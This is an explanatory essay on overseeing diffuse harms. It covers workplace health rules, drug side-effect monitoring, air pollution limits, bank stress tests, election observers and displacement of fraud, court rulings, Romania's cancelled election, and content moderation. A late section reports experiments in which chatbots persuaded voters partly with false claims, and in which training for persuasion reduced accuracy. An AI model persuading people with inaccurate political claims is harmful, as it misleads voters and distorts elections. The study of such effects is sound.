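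The best evidence for a political cause is how much OSHA's rulemaking has varied. The Center for Public Integrity (2015) counted six new health standards in 1978 alone and seven in the two decades before its report, one of which Congress revoked. Cancer was no easier to trace in 1978, but OSHA was then led by Eula Bingham, a presidential appointee who regarded workplace illness as an emergency. Shortly before, according to *Liberalism at Work*, the Ford White House had required detailed economic justification for each of 13 proposed health standards, and OSHA issued only one. In 2025 the agency published 24 proposals to loosen or remove rules, many of them concerning substances such as asbestos, benzene and lead.

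Difficulty of proof and political opposition reinforce each other here. OSHA has to show that a hazard poses a real risk, that the new rule will reduce it, and that industry can afford to comply. Opponents can find more to dispute at each step when the science is less certain. Wilson's explanation is right about why health rules are hard to write, but it doesn't explain why OSHA wrote so many more of them in some years than in others.

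### Medicines: the side effect that looked like ordinary illness

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long relied on reports of suspected side effects. Doctors and patients send them voluntarily, and manufacturers must pass on the ones they receive. FDA staff look for reactions that people report more often for one drug than for others.

Reporting by doctors works well when the reaction is rare and strange. Cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug, sometimes caused muscle tissue to break down and damage the kidneys. Doctors seldom see this reaction, so they suspected the drug and reported it. Bayer withdrew cerivastatin in August 2001, after the FDA had received reports of 31 deaths in the United States.

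The same system can hardly detect a modest rise in a common illness. Suppose a million people take a drug for a year. Normally, one of them would develop a rare form of liver failure, and the drug causes 20 more cases. Normally, 10,000 of them would have heart attacks, and the drug raises that to 13,000. The drug causes 150 times as many heart attacks as liver failures. But a doctor with 50 patients on the drug would see one heart attack about every 18 months instead of every two years. Most of those heart attacks would have another explanation, such as age or smoking, so the doctor would have no reason to report anything.

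Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, had this kind of side effect. The FDA approved it in May 1999 as a painkiller for arthritis, and Merck promoted it as easier on the stomach than older drugs. Merck's VIGOR trial of 8,076 patients confirmed this benefit in November 2000. But 0.4% of the patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, much as aspirin does. VIGOR had no placebo group, so its results could not show whether rofecoxib harmed the heart or naproxen protected it. The FDA added the findings to rofecoxib's label in April 2002, and Merck continued to sell the drug.

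The answer came from APPROVe, a trial testing whether rofecoxib could prevent bowel polyps, which compared the drug with a placebo in 2,586 patients. Forty-six patients taking rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on placebo. The rate on rofecoxib was 1.50 events per 100 patients per year, roughly double the placebo rate of 0.78. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004.

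In 2005 the FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the US. They combined the increase in risk found in trials, the normal rate of heart disease in the records of a large Californian health insurer, and the number of US prescriptions. Merck thought about 20 million Americans had taken the drug, so there would have been one extra case for every 140 to 230 users. The estimate assumes that ordinary patients responded as trial patients did, and it could be well off in either direction. Even a tenth as many cases would far outnumber the cerivastatin deaths that reporting had caught.

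The reporting system can be blamed for only part of the five years. By late 2000 Merck and the FDA both had trial results that pointed to a problem, and the argument was over what the results meant. The FDA then had little power to require a new safety study of a drug already on the market, or a change to its label. Congress gave it both powers in 2007.

### Sentinel

The same 2007 law required the FDA to build a system that could search the records of 100 million patients by 2012. A pilot began in 2009, and the full system, Sentinel, followed in 2016.

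Insurers and health systems keep their own records but arrange them in a common format. When the FDA has a question, it sends each of them the same program. The program identifies people who have just started taking a drug and similar people who have started a different one, then counts how many in each group later have, for example, a heart attack. The FDA compares the rates, so nobody has to suspect that a particular heart attack came from a particular drug. Only the totals need to go back to the FDA. AI companies reluctant to hand over private conversations could contribute to pooled monitoring in much the same way.

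An early case shows how far reports of harm can diverge from the rate of harm. Dabigatran, a drug that prevents blood clots, came on the market in October 2010, and the FDA soon received many reports of serious bleeding. Data from the pilot system showed that bleeding was no more common among new users of dabigatran than among new users of warfarin, the drug it was meant to replace. Doctors reported bleeding on dabigatran because the drug was new, but rarely reported it on warfarin because they had known for half a century that warfarin causes bleeding.

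The quick comparison was partly wrong, however, because it made little allowance for differences in the two groups' age and health. In 2015 Graham and colleagues published a more careful study of about 134,000 elderly Medicare patients. Those on dabigatran had 66% fewer bleeds in the brain than those on warfarin but 28% more serious bleeds in the stomach and gut. The reports had exaggerated a real problem that the quick comparison missed.

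Insurance records also rarely show whether a patient smokes or takes aspirin bought over the counter, and both affect the risk of a heart attack. If Sentinel had existed in 1999, it could probably have detected a doubling of heart attack risk from a drug as popular as rofecoxib. A rise of 10% would be much harder to separate from differences between patients, however many records the FDA searched.

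### Air: a harm with no identifiable victims

Fine particles are specks less than 2.5 micrometres across that come from sources such as engines, power stations and wood fires. They get deep into the lungs and raise the risk of heart and lung disease. Millions of sources emit them and everybody breathes them, so the harm is very diffuse.

Cutting fine-particle pollution accounts for much of the benefit that the US government claims for all regulation. In the early 2010s the White House budget office credited the EPA with roughly 60–80% of the benefits it could put a dollar value on across major federal rules. Almost all of the EPA's share came from cleaner air, mostly from fewer fine particles. In a 2011 study, the EPA estimated that the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act would prevent 230,000 early deaths in 2020. The agency was assessing its own work, but measured levels of fine particles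 did fall by more than a third between 2000 and 2023.

The evidence began with studies that followed people for years. In the Six Cities study, published in 1993, Douglas Dockery and colleagues tracked 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjustment for smoking and other differences, the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city, Steubenville, Ohio, than in the least polluted, Portage, Wisconsin. Two years later, a study of about 550,000 people in 151 metropolitan areas found that the death rate was 17% higher in the most polluted areas than in the least polluted.

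People in dirty cities differ from people in clean ones in ways a study can fail to measure, and industry groups demanded to see the data. An independent team obtained the original records, reanalysed both studies and in 2000 reported much the same results. A strike also created a natural experiment by closing a steel mill in Utah Valley for 13 months in 1986 and 1987. The economist Arden Pope found that children's hospital admissions for breathing problems were two to three times as high in the winters when the mill was open as when it was closed. His study covered larger particles as well as fine ones, and it measured a short-term effect on children, not years lost from adults' lives. Still, differences in who lived there can't easily explain the result.

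The Clean Air Act then let the EPA act on such evidence without tracing individual cases. It requires the agency to limit the concentration of certain pollutants in outdoor air to a level that protects public health with an adequate margin of safety. Monitors measure whether each area meets the limit. If an area fails, the state must plan how to meet it, and the state decides how much to demand from power stations, lorries and factories.

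Industry challenged the EPA's 1997 air-quality limits, the rule over which Hall and Miler had counted lobbyists' contacts, partly because the agency had not weighed the costs. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Clean Air Act does not allow the EPA to consider costs when it sets such limits, though states can consider them when they decide how to comply. OSHA, which also deals with slow disease from things people breathe, does have to show that its limits are affordable.

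The Act also requires the EPA to review each limit every five years, and anyone can sue if it doesn't. The American Lung Association sued when the EPA was late, and the court order it won led to the 1997 rule. The Occupational Safety and Health Act sets no such schedule, which helps explain why so many of OSHA's limits date from the agency's first years.

There are reasonable objections to the EPA's figures. Much of the claimed benefit comes from areas that already meet the limit, where it depends on the assumption that particles are still harmful at low concentrations. Later studies of cleaner places support that assumption, but the size of the effect there is less certain. The dollar total also depends heavily on the value the EPA assigns to avoiding an early death.

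By early 2026 the EPA was using this uncertainty to argue for doing less. In February 2024 it had lowered the annual limit on fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre, which it estimated would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032. In November 2025, under a new administration, it asked a federal appeals court to strike down that limit. In January 2026 it stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles when it assessed new rules, arguing that earlier estimates had implied too much precision. It continued to count the costs to industry, and a benefit without a dollar value tends to count as zero when weighed against costs. The EPA still had a duty to set a limit, which only Congress can repeal.

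### Banks: sound one by one, fragile together

Before 2008, bank supervisors mostly examined banks one at a time. Their main check was whether each bank had enough *capital*, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or other lenders lose anything. This approach can make an individual bank safer while making the banking system more fragile.

Suppose a bank has loans and securities worth 100 and capital of 5, exactly the 5% its supervisor requires. If its assets lose 1% of their value, it has assets of 99 and capital of 4. To get back to 5%, it can shrink to 80 by selling assets worth 19. For a single bank this is prudent, and its supervisor would approve. If every bank does it at once, prices fall, each bank loses more capital, and all of them have to sell again, even though none has broken a rule. Something like this happened in 2007 and 2008, when many banks held similar mortgage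 securities and could not find buyers for them.

In February 2009 US regulators began testing the 19 largest banking companies against the same hypothetical recession. They estimated each company's losses, which totaled about $600 billion over two years. In May they published the results for each bank and told ten of them to add a total of about $75 billion in capital. Because the order specified an amount of money, a bank couldn't comply just by lending less. The economists Samuel Hanson, Anil Kashyap and Jeremy Stein later recommended ordering banks to raise a set amount of capital as a general principle for supervision in a crisis.

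Congress made such stress tests a regular requirement in 2010. International rules agreed that year introduced a *countercyclical buffer*, extra capital that regulators can require during a lending boom and release in a downturn.

The evidence that stress tests work is encouraging but limited. The largest US banks roughly doubled their capital relative to their risks between 2009 and the mid-2010s. Confidence in them recovered soon after the first test, but the Treasury had also promised to supply any capital they couldn't raise, so the recovery can't be attributed to the test alone. Large banks kept lending through the pandemic in 2020, again with enormous government support.

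The most convincing evidence comes from Spain, which from 2000 made its banks set aside extra reserves in good years. Gabriel Jiménez and colleagues compared firms whose banks had larger reserves with firms whose banks had smaller ones. During the crisis, an additional percentage point of reserves increased the credit available to a bank's borrowers by about 9 percentage points and employment at those firms by about 6. But the reserves were much too small for the collapse of the Spanish property market, and Spain needed about €41 billion of European money to rescue its banks.

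A stress test also covers only the shock its designers think of. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. It had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve had not yet put the bank through its stress test, and in 2022 the test's severe scenario assumed that rates would fall. Many other banks had similar losses, so the failure was partly due to a shared risk that the system-wide test missed. Ordinary supervision of the bank itself also failed. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as comparable banks.

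The buffer is also politically hard to use, because regulators have to raise it during a boom, when banks are profitable and borrowers are happy. The Bank of England has done so, and it cut the buffer to zero when the pandemic struck. The Federal Reserve has never raised its buffer above zero.

### Conditions the successes shared

Air quality regulation is the clearest success of the four, and system-wide bank supervision is a partial one. Sentinel fixed a specific weakness in drug safety. All three depend on data collected whether or not anyone complains: air monitor readings, banks' financial returns and insurance records. OSHA has no comparable data on what workers breathe. Its inspectors measure exposure when they visit, and in 1980 the workplaces they inspected employed only 5% of the private-sector workers it covered.

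The air and bank regulators can also act on a total without proving who harmed whom. The EPA limits the concentration of a pollutant and leaves the states to divide up the cuts, while bank regulators use stress tests to turn the danger to the system into a capital requirement for each bank. The FDA usually deals with a single manufacturer, so responsibility is easier to assign, but it has no fixed level of extra risk at which it must act, so a finding from Sentinel can still lead to the sort of argument that followed VIGOR.

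Deadlines seem to matter as much as data. The EPA has to review its air limits every five years and can lose in court if it doesn't, and the law requires regular stress tests of banks. Where officials could choose when to act on a slow harm, as with OSHA's exposure limits and the US countercyclical buffer, they often didn't act.

Four regulators are too few to show that these conditions are enough, and they don't include the many agencies that never tried. Congress ordered Sentinel after rofecoxib and regular stress tests after the financial crisis, so in both cases the harm was highly visible before anyone built a system to look for it. The Clean Air Act is a more hopeful precedent because its timetable forced the EPA to consider new evidence on fine particles without waiting for a catastrophe.

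## Judging election oversight: polling-day fraud and the months before it

People who rig elections usually know that observers are coming and can plan around them. A party can send its ballot stuffers to a different polling station, or cheat months earlier, before most observers arrive. *Displacement* is a shift of misconduct to places, times or forms that the overseer does not watch. It makes the overseer's figures hard to interpret, because a fall in recorded violations may reflect less cheating or only displacement.

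Elections are a good setting for measuring displacement because researchers can assign observers at random and many governments publish results for each polling station. Experiments show fairly clearly that observers reduce fraud in the places they visit, and that some of the fraud moves elsewhere. The evidence on the months before polling day is weaker, though manipulation in that period may do more damage.

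### What observers change at a polling station

Armenia's president, Robert Kocharian, stood for re-election in February 2003. Observers saw ballot stuffing, vote buying and intimidation during the vote. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), an intergovernmental body, had sent 233 observers. Its staff picked each team's polling stations arbitrarily from the full list, aiming only to cover the country without overlaps.

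The political scientist Susan Hyde realised that this worked much like a lottery. If observers made no difference, Kocharian should have done equally well at visited and unvisited stations. He averaged 54.2% at unvisited stations and 48.3% at visited ones. His official national share was 49.48%, just short of the majority he needed to avoid a run-off. Good Authority, a political science website, quotes Hyde's conclusion that observers may have caused the second round. The effect also seems to have lasted into the run-off. Stations that observers visited only in the first round gave Kocharian about 4 points less in the second than stations they never visited, perhaps because local officials expected observers to return.

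The *Report on the Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods* points out that the 6-point gap need not reflect fraud, because the observers' presence could have affected the vote indirectly. Hyde's own experiment in Indonesia in 2004 supports this concern. The Carter Center, a US observer group, assigned its teams there by a real lottery, and few people suspected fraud, yet the incumbent did better where observers went. Mysliwiec and Barnes (2025), in *Evidence on Fostering Fair, Inclusive & Nonviolent Elections*, a review for the research centre J-PAL, suggest that observed polling stations may have stayed open until the official closing time, which gave the incumbent's supporters longer to vote.

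The other difficulty is displacement, where a party moves its fraud to stations without observers. Suppose fraud adds 3 points to the incumbent's share at every station, and observers then visit half of the stations. If the party moves all its fraud to the other half, the incumbent gains nothing at visited stations and 6 points at the rest. The comparison shows a gap of 6 points, even though the observers have prevented no fraud. Hyde's design cannot rule this out, but the OSCE kept its routes secret, which would have made such a complete move hard to organise.

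Observers visiting a polling station also could not see what voters had been watching on television. The Moscow Times' *In Futile Pursuit of Armenia's Election Vermin* reported that the country's main independent channel had lost its licence the year before. It cited a study in which 93% of public television's coverage of Kocharian was positive or neutral, while coverage of the opposition was negative about as often as it was positive.

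### Fraud that moves nearby

To measure displacement, researchers need some places too far from any observer for fraud to move there. Ichino and Schündeln (2012), in *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?*, built this comparison into an experiment on voter registration in Ghana in 2008. Parties there had a reason to pad the register, because extra ballots look suspicious without names to match them. The electoral commission expected about 800,000 new voters and registered nearly 2 million. Some were people who had lost their cards and mistakenly registered again, but the excess was still far larger than the margin in that December's presidential run-off, which was under 50,000 votes.

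Ichino and Schündeln used two lotteries. One chose 13 constituencies to receive observers and 26 to receive none. The other chose about a quarter of the electoral areas inside the 13 constituencies for visits. They then compared the growth in registration since 2004 across all 868 areas, using a model that in simplified form is

growth = baseline + *a* (constituency has observers) + *b* (area has an observer) + *c* × (number of observed areas within 5 km).

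They estimated *a* at −4.1 percentage points, *b* at −3.5 and *c* at +2.7. An observer therefore reduced registration in the area visited, and raised it in areas nearby. Party agents often drove supporters to registration centres by bus or van, so they could respond to an observer by driving to a different one. Zimmerman and Young, in *Spillover Effects of Observers in Ghana*, combine the estimates, with a small adjustment for observed areas that are close together:

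| Electoral area in a constituency with observers | Registration growth compared with constituencies without observers |
|---|---|
| Observed, no other observed area within 5 km | −7.6 points |
| Observed, one other observed area within 5 km | −5.9 points |
| Not observed, no observed area within 5 km | −4.1 points |
| Not observed, one observed area within 5 km | −1.4 points |

The figures in the table, all negative, may overstate the observers' effect, because many areas had several observed neighbours and the −4.1 estimate is itself uncertain. In a simpler comparison that ignores distance, unobserved areas grew only 0.6 points less than areas in constituencies without observers, and observed areas grew a further 1.6 points less. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. Since observers covered a quarter of the areas, the average reduction across a whole constituency is about one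 point, and may be zero. Zimmerman and Young recommend even a small deployment of observers as a worthwhile investment, which seems optimistic given these estimates.

Registration is also an indirect measure of fraud. A padded register makes fraud possible but doesn't show that anyone used the extra names. An observer might also slow honest registration by making officials more careful.

At Ghana's next election, in 2012, Joseph Asunka and colleagues studied fraud on polling day. As Hanson describes in *Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana*, a lottery assigned constituencies to have observers at 30%, 50% or 80% of their polling stations, and another chose the stations. If parties move fraud away from observers, unobserved stations should have more of it in constituencies with more observers. The researchers counted stations with more ballots in the box than people who had voted, or more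 voters than names on the register. Fraud by this measure was about 60% less likely at observed stations. Even where observers were dense, cases of more voters than names on the register rose by only 13% at unobserved stations.

That average combines two different responses. In constituencies that one party dominated, that party moved a lot of fraud to unobserved stations. In competitive constituencies, fraud fell even at stations without observers, but violence moved to those stations instead. *Electoral fraud or violence* (2019), the published article, attributes the difference to local organisation. A party needs well-connected local agents to arrange fraud at another station, but much less organisation to start a fight there. An overseer that tracked only ballots would have missed the violence and counted the competitive constituencies as a complete success.

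The counts miss bribes, threats and anything else that leaves the totals consistent. Even so, the design is a useful model for other overseers. An inspectorate that inspects a larger share of sites in some districts than in others can learn whether misconduct rises at the sites it skips, which it can't learn if it inspects the same share everywhere.

Monitoring can reduce fraud at nearby polling stations instead of displacing it there. In Afghanistan, researchers told election officials that they would photograph the results posted at polling centres and compare them with the forms that reached the national count. Mysliwiec and Barnes report that damage to election materials fell by 11 percentage points, from 19%, and that fraud also fell at neighbouring stations. Citizen reporting can also deter fraud. In Colombia's 2019 mayoral elections, Facebook advertisements encouraging citizens to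 report irregularities led to more reports and fewer irregularities, especially where researchers had warned the candidates. Still, *Seeing what Citizens Miss* (2026) argues that trained monitors provide information about election violence that public reporting does not.

### Moving the manipulation to an earlier date

A party that moves fraud a few kilometres still leaves traces in the count, but the count may be accurate if the party instead silences a newspaper a year before the vote. The Electoral Integrity Project's *Electoral Integrity Global Report 2023* (2023) found that campaign finance and campaign media scored lowest of all stages of elections worldwide, as in previous years, while voting procedures and the count scored well. These are summary ratings, so they can't show whether observers caused the difference.

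*All Quiet on Election Day?* (Daxecker 2012) used 301 rounds of African elections between 1990 and 2009 to test whether observers change the timing of violence. The hypothesis was that politicians avoid attacking opponents in front of foreign observers and attack them during the campaign instead. The published version (2014) reports that violence before the election was more common when observers were present, but that observers had no effect on election-day violence.

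This only partly fits the theory, because if politicians were moving a fixed amount of violence away from polling day, polling day should have become more peaceful. It may already have been too peaceful to improve much, or observers may have gone to countries where they expected a violent campaign. Observers were not randomly assigned to countries, so Daxecker's result is much less secure than those from the experiments in Ghana.

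The most worrying claim about election monitoring is that it can do damage that outlasts the election. In 2012 the political scientists Alberto Simpser and Daniela Donno examined 944 elections held between 1990 and 2007. They found that monitoring by the more rigorous organisations was followed by declines in the rule of law, media freedom and the quality of public administration. They argue that a government that can no longer safely stuff ballot boxes tries to control judges, journalists and civil servants instead, and can use them for other purposes once the election is over. A captured court may then do harm for decades, well beyond the single result that ballot stuffing would have corrupted.

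The Wilson Quarterly's *Obsolete Observers?* uses Armenia as an example. After the OSCE condemned the 2003 election, Kocharian's government encouraged biased coverage and pressed public employees to campaign for it. Its allies won the 2007 parliamentary election, which observers judged acceptable. Foreign governments add to the incentive to manipulate elections before polling day by reacting mainly to fraud on the day itself. In Ukraine in 2004, the United States and the European Union condemned the presidential election only when evidence of falsified votes appeared, although the government had already cracked down on independent news media and somebody had poisoned the opposition candidate.

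Simpser and Donno's result is a correlation. Observers pay most attention to countries where democracy is in doubt, and courts and newspapers in those countries might have declined anyway. Still, opposition parties behave as though the mechanism were real. Another paper by Hyde, with Emily Beaulieu, quoted in Good Authority, found that international monitors make opposition boycotts more likely. An opposition party loses most when observers certify an election that the government rigged before polling day, so it may prefer to boycott.

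This is a reason to judge observers by the whole campaign, not to send them home. If they left, a government that had damaged the courts because observers made ballot stuffing risky might return to ballot stuffing while keeping control of the courts. Mysliwiec and Barnes also warn that observation may have little effect in electoral autocracies, where the ruling party can block candidates, ban rallies and campaign with state money long before anybody votes.

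### Whether longer missions change the verdict

The better observer organisations can answer part of this criticism, because they no longer observe only polling day. The OSCE's election office, ODIHR, posts long-term observers around a country for several weeks. According to ODIHR's *Handbook for the Observation of Election Campaigns and Political Environments* (2021), they meet candidates, officials and civic groups, follow the campaign, and send weekly reports and separate reports on rallies and incidents. A political analyst combines their reports with other research on subjects such as freedom of assembly and the misuse of public resources. Full missions also have a media analyst, whose team times each contestant's coverage and records its tone.

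The handbook treats this as part of the test, warning that an election may follow procedure and still fall short of being democratic if voters have no real choice or the government restricts basic freedoms. ODIHR's report on Hungary's 2022 parliamentary election applied this approach, finding that the vote was well run but that the contestants had not competed on equal terms because of biased media, opaque campaign funding and the overlap between the ruling party and the state.

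Missions have extended the method to online campaigning. ODIHR's *Guidelines for Observation of Election Campaigns on Social Networks* sets out how its observers should assess these campaigns. EU missions have regularly included a social media analyst since 2021, according to *Latest methodological developments*, a page from EODS, the EU project that supports the bloc's election observers. The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, updated its guidance on the subject again in its *Handbook for EU Election Observation* (2025).

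It is less clear how much the extra work changes the conclusions. Mochtak, Drnovsky and Lesschaeve (2022), in *Bias in the eye of beholder?*, analysed 303 final reports that the OSCE published between 1995 and 2020. They picked ten very favourable and ten very critical reports, and used software to place the others on a scale between them by their vocabulary. The reports' positions closely matched ratings by V-Dem, an academic project that surveys country experts. The match grew closer over time, as one would expect if observation methods had improved.

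That doesn't show how much long-term observers contributed, and some of the experts had probably read the OSCE's reports. Mochtak and colleagues also found that larger missions wrote more negative reports, but the OSCE may send larger missions to worse elections. The most direct evidence comes from Daxecker, who found a weaker link between observers and campaign violence when missions paid more attention to the pre-election period. This held only for violence by groups outside the state, so the added attention apparently didn't affect violence by governments, which have the most power over a campaign.

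Political pressure limits what any method can do. Mochtak and colleagues found that the OSCE's reports on Russia and its allies were too lenient, possibly because the OSCE had become defensive. They had expected the reports to be too harsh, since these countries have complained for two decades that the OSCE treats them unfairly. Kelley (2009) had already noted in *D-Minus Elections* that international monitors sometimes endorse highly flawed elections.

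Authoritarian leaders also invite sympathetic organisations to observe elections, to offset criticism from established observers, as Morrison, Savun and colleagues describe in *Competing Verdicts*. In 115 countries that were not liberal democracies, elections were followed by less protest and dispute when observer missions disagreed. Such disagreement is harder to create over a stuffed ballot box than over whether television coverage was fair, so even a conscientious mission has a reason to put polling-day evidence first.

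### Influence that American courts leave alone

Election observers can criticise legal conduct, but courts and regulators need a rule to act on. Two US Supreme Court decisions show how such a rule can be designed to exclude diffuse influence.

*McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014) concerned two federal limits on political donations. A donor could give at most $2,600 per election to any one candidate, and at most $123,200 over two years to all candidates, parties and committees together. Shaun McCutcheon, an Alabama businessman, wanted to support more candidates than the overall cap allowed. The Supreme Court struck down that cap by five votes to four and left the limit for each candidate in place.

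Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress may restrict donations only to prevent quid pro quo corruption (an exchange of money for official acts) or the appearance of it. He did not count the influence and access that come from supporting a politician as corruption. He reasoned that voters back candidates who share their views and expect them to respond once elected, so a law against influence would let the government decide whose political activity is too effective. He also argued that if a donor can give $5,200 to each of nine candidates without corrupting them, it is hard to see how a smaller gift to a tenth would corrupt that candidate.

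That argument works if corruption happens between one donor and one politician, but not if the harm lies in the total given, as Justice Stephen Breyer believed. In his dissent, he calculated that without the overall cap a single donor could channel about $3.6 million to one party and its candidates in two years, and argued that ordinary citizens lose their voice in government when a few donors have that much access. Better measurement would not have settled this disagreement, because it is about what the harm is.

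In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the harm was much easier to measure. Republicans in North Carolina had openly drawn the state's congressional districts to win 10 of its 13 seats, and in 2016 they won 10 with about 53% of the vote. Democrats had drawn a similarly partisan map in Maryland. Roberts, again writing for a majority of five, acknowledged that such maps can produce results that seem unjust, but held that federal courts cannot hear complaints that a map is too partisan. He reasoned that the Constitution lets politicians draw districts, and that politicians will always consider their parties' interests. Judges would therefore have to decide how much partisanship is too much, and he saw no legal standard for deciding that.

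Justice Elena Kagan replied that courts didn't need a theory of fair representation. One expert had used a computer to draw 3,000 maps of North Carolina by the state's own non-partisan criteria, and every one would have given Democrats at least one more seat than the real map did. A court could use the range of simulated maps as a baseline and strike down only the most extreme outliers.

Kagan's answer on measurement is convincing, but Roberts's worry about judges choosing winners is harder to dismiss. Later events in North Carolina lend it some support. The state's supreme court ruled against partisan maps under the state constitution in 2022, then reversed itself in 2023, after an election had given the other party's judges a majority. The federal courts had excellent evidence of gerrymandering but decided that they had no authority to act, so a reviewer would be wrong to criticise them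 for missing it.

### Romania cancels an election

Romania's Constitutional Court went to the other extreme in December 2024 and cancelled a whole presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had placed well behind the leaders, had won the first round on 24 November with about 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. On 2 December, after a recount, the court confirmed the result. Two days later the president declassified intelligence reports on the campaign. The court cancelled the election on 6 December, two days before the run-off, when Romanians abroad had already begun to vote.

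The intelligence reports described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, and one user who had paid $381,000 to people promoting Georgescu. They also described cyberattacks on election systems, but presented no evidence that anyone had altered votes. The court found that undeclared money and hidden online promotion had distorted voters' choice and denied the candidates equal opportunities, but it did not estimate how many votes this had affected.

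Elena Lasconi, the pro-European candidate who would have faced Georgescu in the run-off, condemned the decision. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, published an urgent report on when courts may annul elections. The Commission accepted that an online campaign could justify annulment, but only in exceptional circumstances. It said the court should identify the violations precisely, show that they could have affected the result, and not rely solely on classified intelligence, which outsiders cannot check.

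Later findings complicated the story, but none measured the effect on voters. Snoop, a Romanian investigative outlet, reported that tax officials had traced funding for one of the suspicious TikTok campaigns to the National Liberal Party, a mainstream rival of Georgescu. The party said somebody had hijacked its campaign. In September 2025 prosecutors charged Georgescu over an alleged plot against the constitutional order after the annulment, and said Russia had been behind a wider online influence operation. Georgescu denied wrongdoing.

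The repeat election is indirect evidence that a candidate like Georgescu could win a large vote without the original TikTok campaign. The authorities barred Georgescu from standing, and George Simion, another nationalist, took up the cause. Simion's first-round vote share rose from 14% in November to 41% in May 2025, though he lost the run-off to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest. Anger about the annulment may have increased Simion's support.

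The court had reasonable evidence that somebody broke campaign rules but very little evidence of how large the effect was, yet it chose the most drastic remedy available. Before polling day, a campaign finance regulator could have investigated a heavily promoted candidate's declaration of zero spending, and a fine or an order to label the videos might have been enough. Because nobody investigated in time, the court had to choose between accepting a tainted result and cancelling more than nine million votes.

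### Persuasion by chatbot, and AI in campaign advertisements

Researchers now have better estimates of how much AI can change voters' opinions than Romania's judges had of TikTok's effect. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans discuss the 2024 presidential election with a chatbot that argued for one candidate. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier studies found for campaign advertisements. One supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by about 10 points. The chatbots persuaded people mostly with factual claims and evidence, some of it wrong, and those arguing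 for right-wing candidates made more false claims.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Science, 2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported a larger set of experiments, in which nearly 77,000 people in the UK talked to 19 models about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it as much as 51% more persuasive, while tailoring its arguments to the individual added little. The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. More than a third of the persuasive effect remained a month later.

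These estimates are per person, for people who had agreed to a conversation as part of a study. The effect on an election also depends on whether the chatbots all push voters the same way. Suppose a country has 10 million voters and one in ten asks a chatbot for advice, in line with AlgoSoc's estimate for the Netherlands. If 2% of those million people changed their vote (an invented figure) and half moved in each direction, the parties' totals would hardly change. If the chatbots all leaned the same way, as those in the Dutch test did, one side could gain 20,000 votes without anyone intending it or breaking a rule.

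AI-made advertisements are much easier to count. Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting them in the US midterm elections, more than 3,000 times the amount in 2024, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, November 2026). About 90% of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Fortune, October 2026) describes uses ranging from replacing stock footage to a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them did not disclose it.

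The missing labels are not necessarily violations. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, decided in September 2024 not to write a special rule for AI, and said its existing ban on fraudulently impersonating candidates applied whatever technology a campaign used. That ban could cover some deepfakes, but not a misleading scene that impersonates nobody. Labels would also be a poor guide to harm, since they would be required for computer-generated scenery but not for a lie filmed conventionally.

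Advertising spending gives some indication of how many people saw the advertisements, but not of how many changed their minds. Election overseers usually don't even know how many people were exposed to what chatbots said about an election. Analysts can read public posts on social media, but chatbot conversations are private, and only the companies can see how many people asked about the election and what the chatbot told them. An outside body can still repeat the Dutch regulator's test, preferably every week of a campaign, so that it can report any tilt in the chatbots' answers before it is too late for voters to hear about it.

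## Judging content moderation: single posts and cumulative exposure

Social media companies have the exposure data that election overseers lack. Facebook can find out how many people saw a post, how often they saw it and what else was in their feeds that day. Its moderators use little of this data because they only have to decide whether one post breaks one rule.

### How moderators decide

Software scores each new post for how likely it is to break a rule, such as a ban on inciting violence. If the score is high enough, the software removes the post or shows it to fewer people. A human reviewer who finds a violation usually adds a strike to the account, and enough strikes lead to a suspension. The platform can also remove a group once it contains enough violations. If a platform uses outside fact-checkers, they also rate one claim at a time.

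There are good reasons to judge posts one at a time. The person who wrote the post gets a specific explanation and can appeal, and thousands of reviewers in different countries can apply the same written rule. A company that handles millions of cases a day could hardly manage without a similar method.

A decision about one post ignores how many people will see it, what else they have seen, and usually whether its author is acting with others. In Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* (2021), Lisa Kaplan, whose company tracks online threats, discusses the false claims of election fraud that preceded the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. She thought no single post would necessarily make somebody bring zip ties to the Capitol, and blamed a "slow drip narrative".

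Removing many posts doesn't necessarily shrink the problem. *Long-term resilience of online battle over vaccines and beyond* (2025) notes that Facebook removed over 3,000 accounts and 20 million pieces of vaccine misinformation, yet about 20% of American parents still express hesitancy about vaccines. It argues that removals fail because they leave the relationships between users intact. These figures don't show that removals failed, since hesitancy might have been higher without them. A study of Twitter, *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, offers better evidence. Vaccine-sceptical communities produced roughly 25% of the tweets in its sample before Twitter introduced its pandemic rules and roughly 60% by the end of 2022. Their share could have grown because everyone else lost interest, but all but one of these communities also became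 more active than their own earlier trends predicted while Twitter was suspending accounts after five strikes.

### Facebook and Stop the Steal

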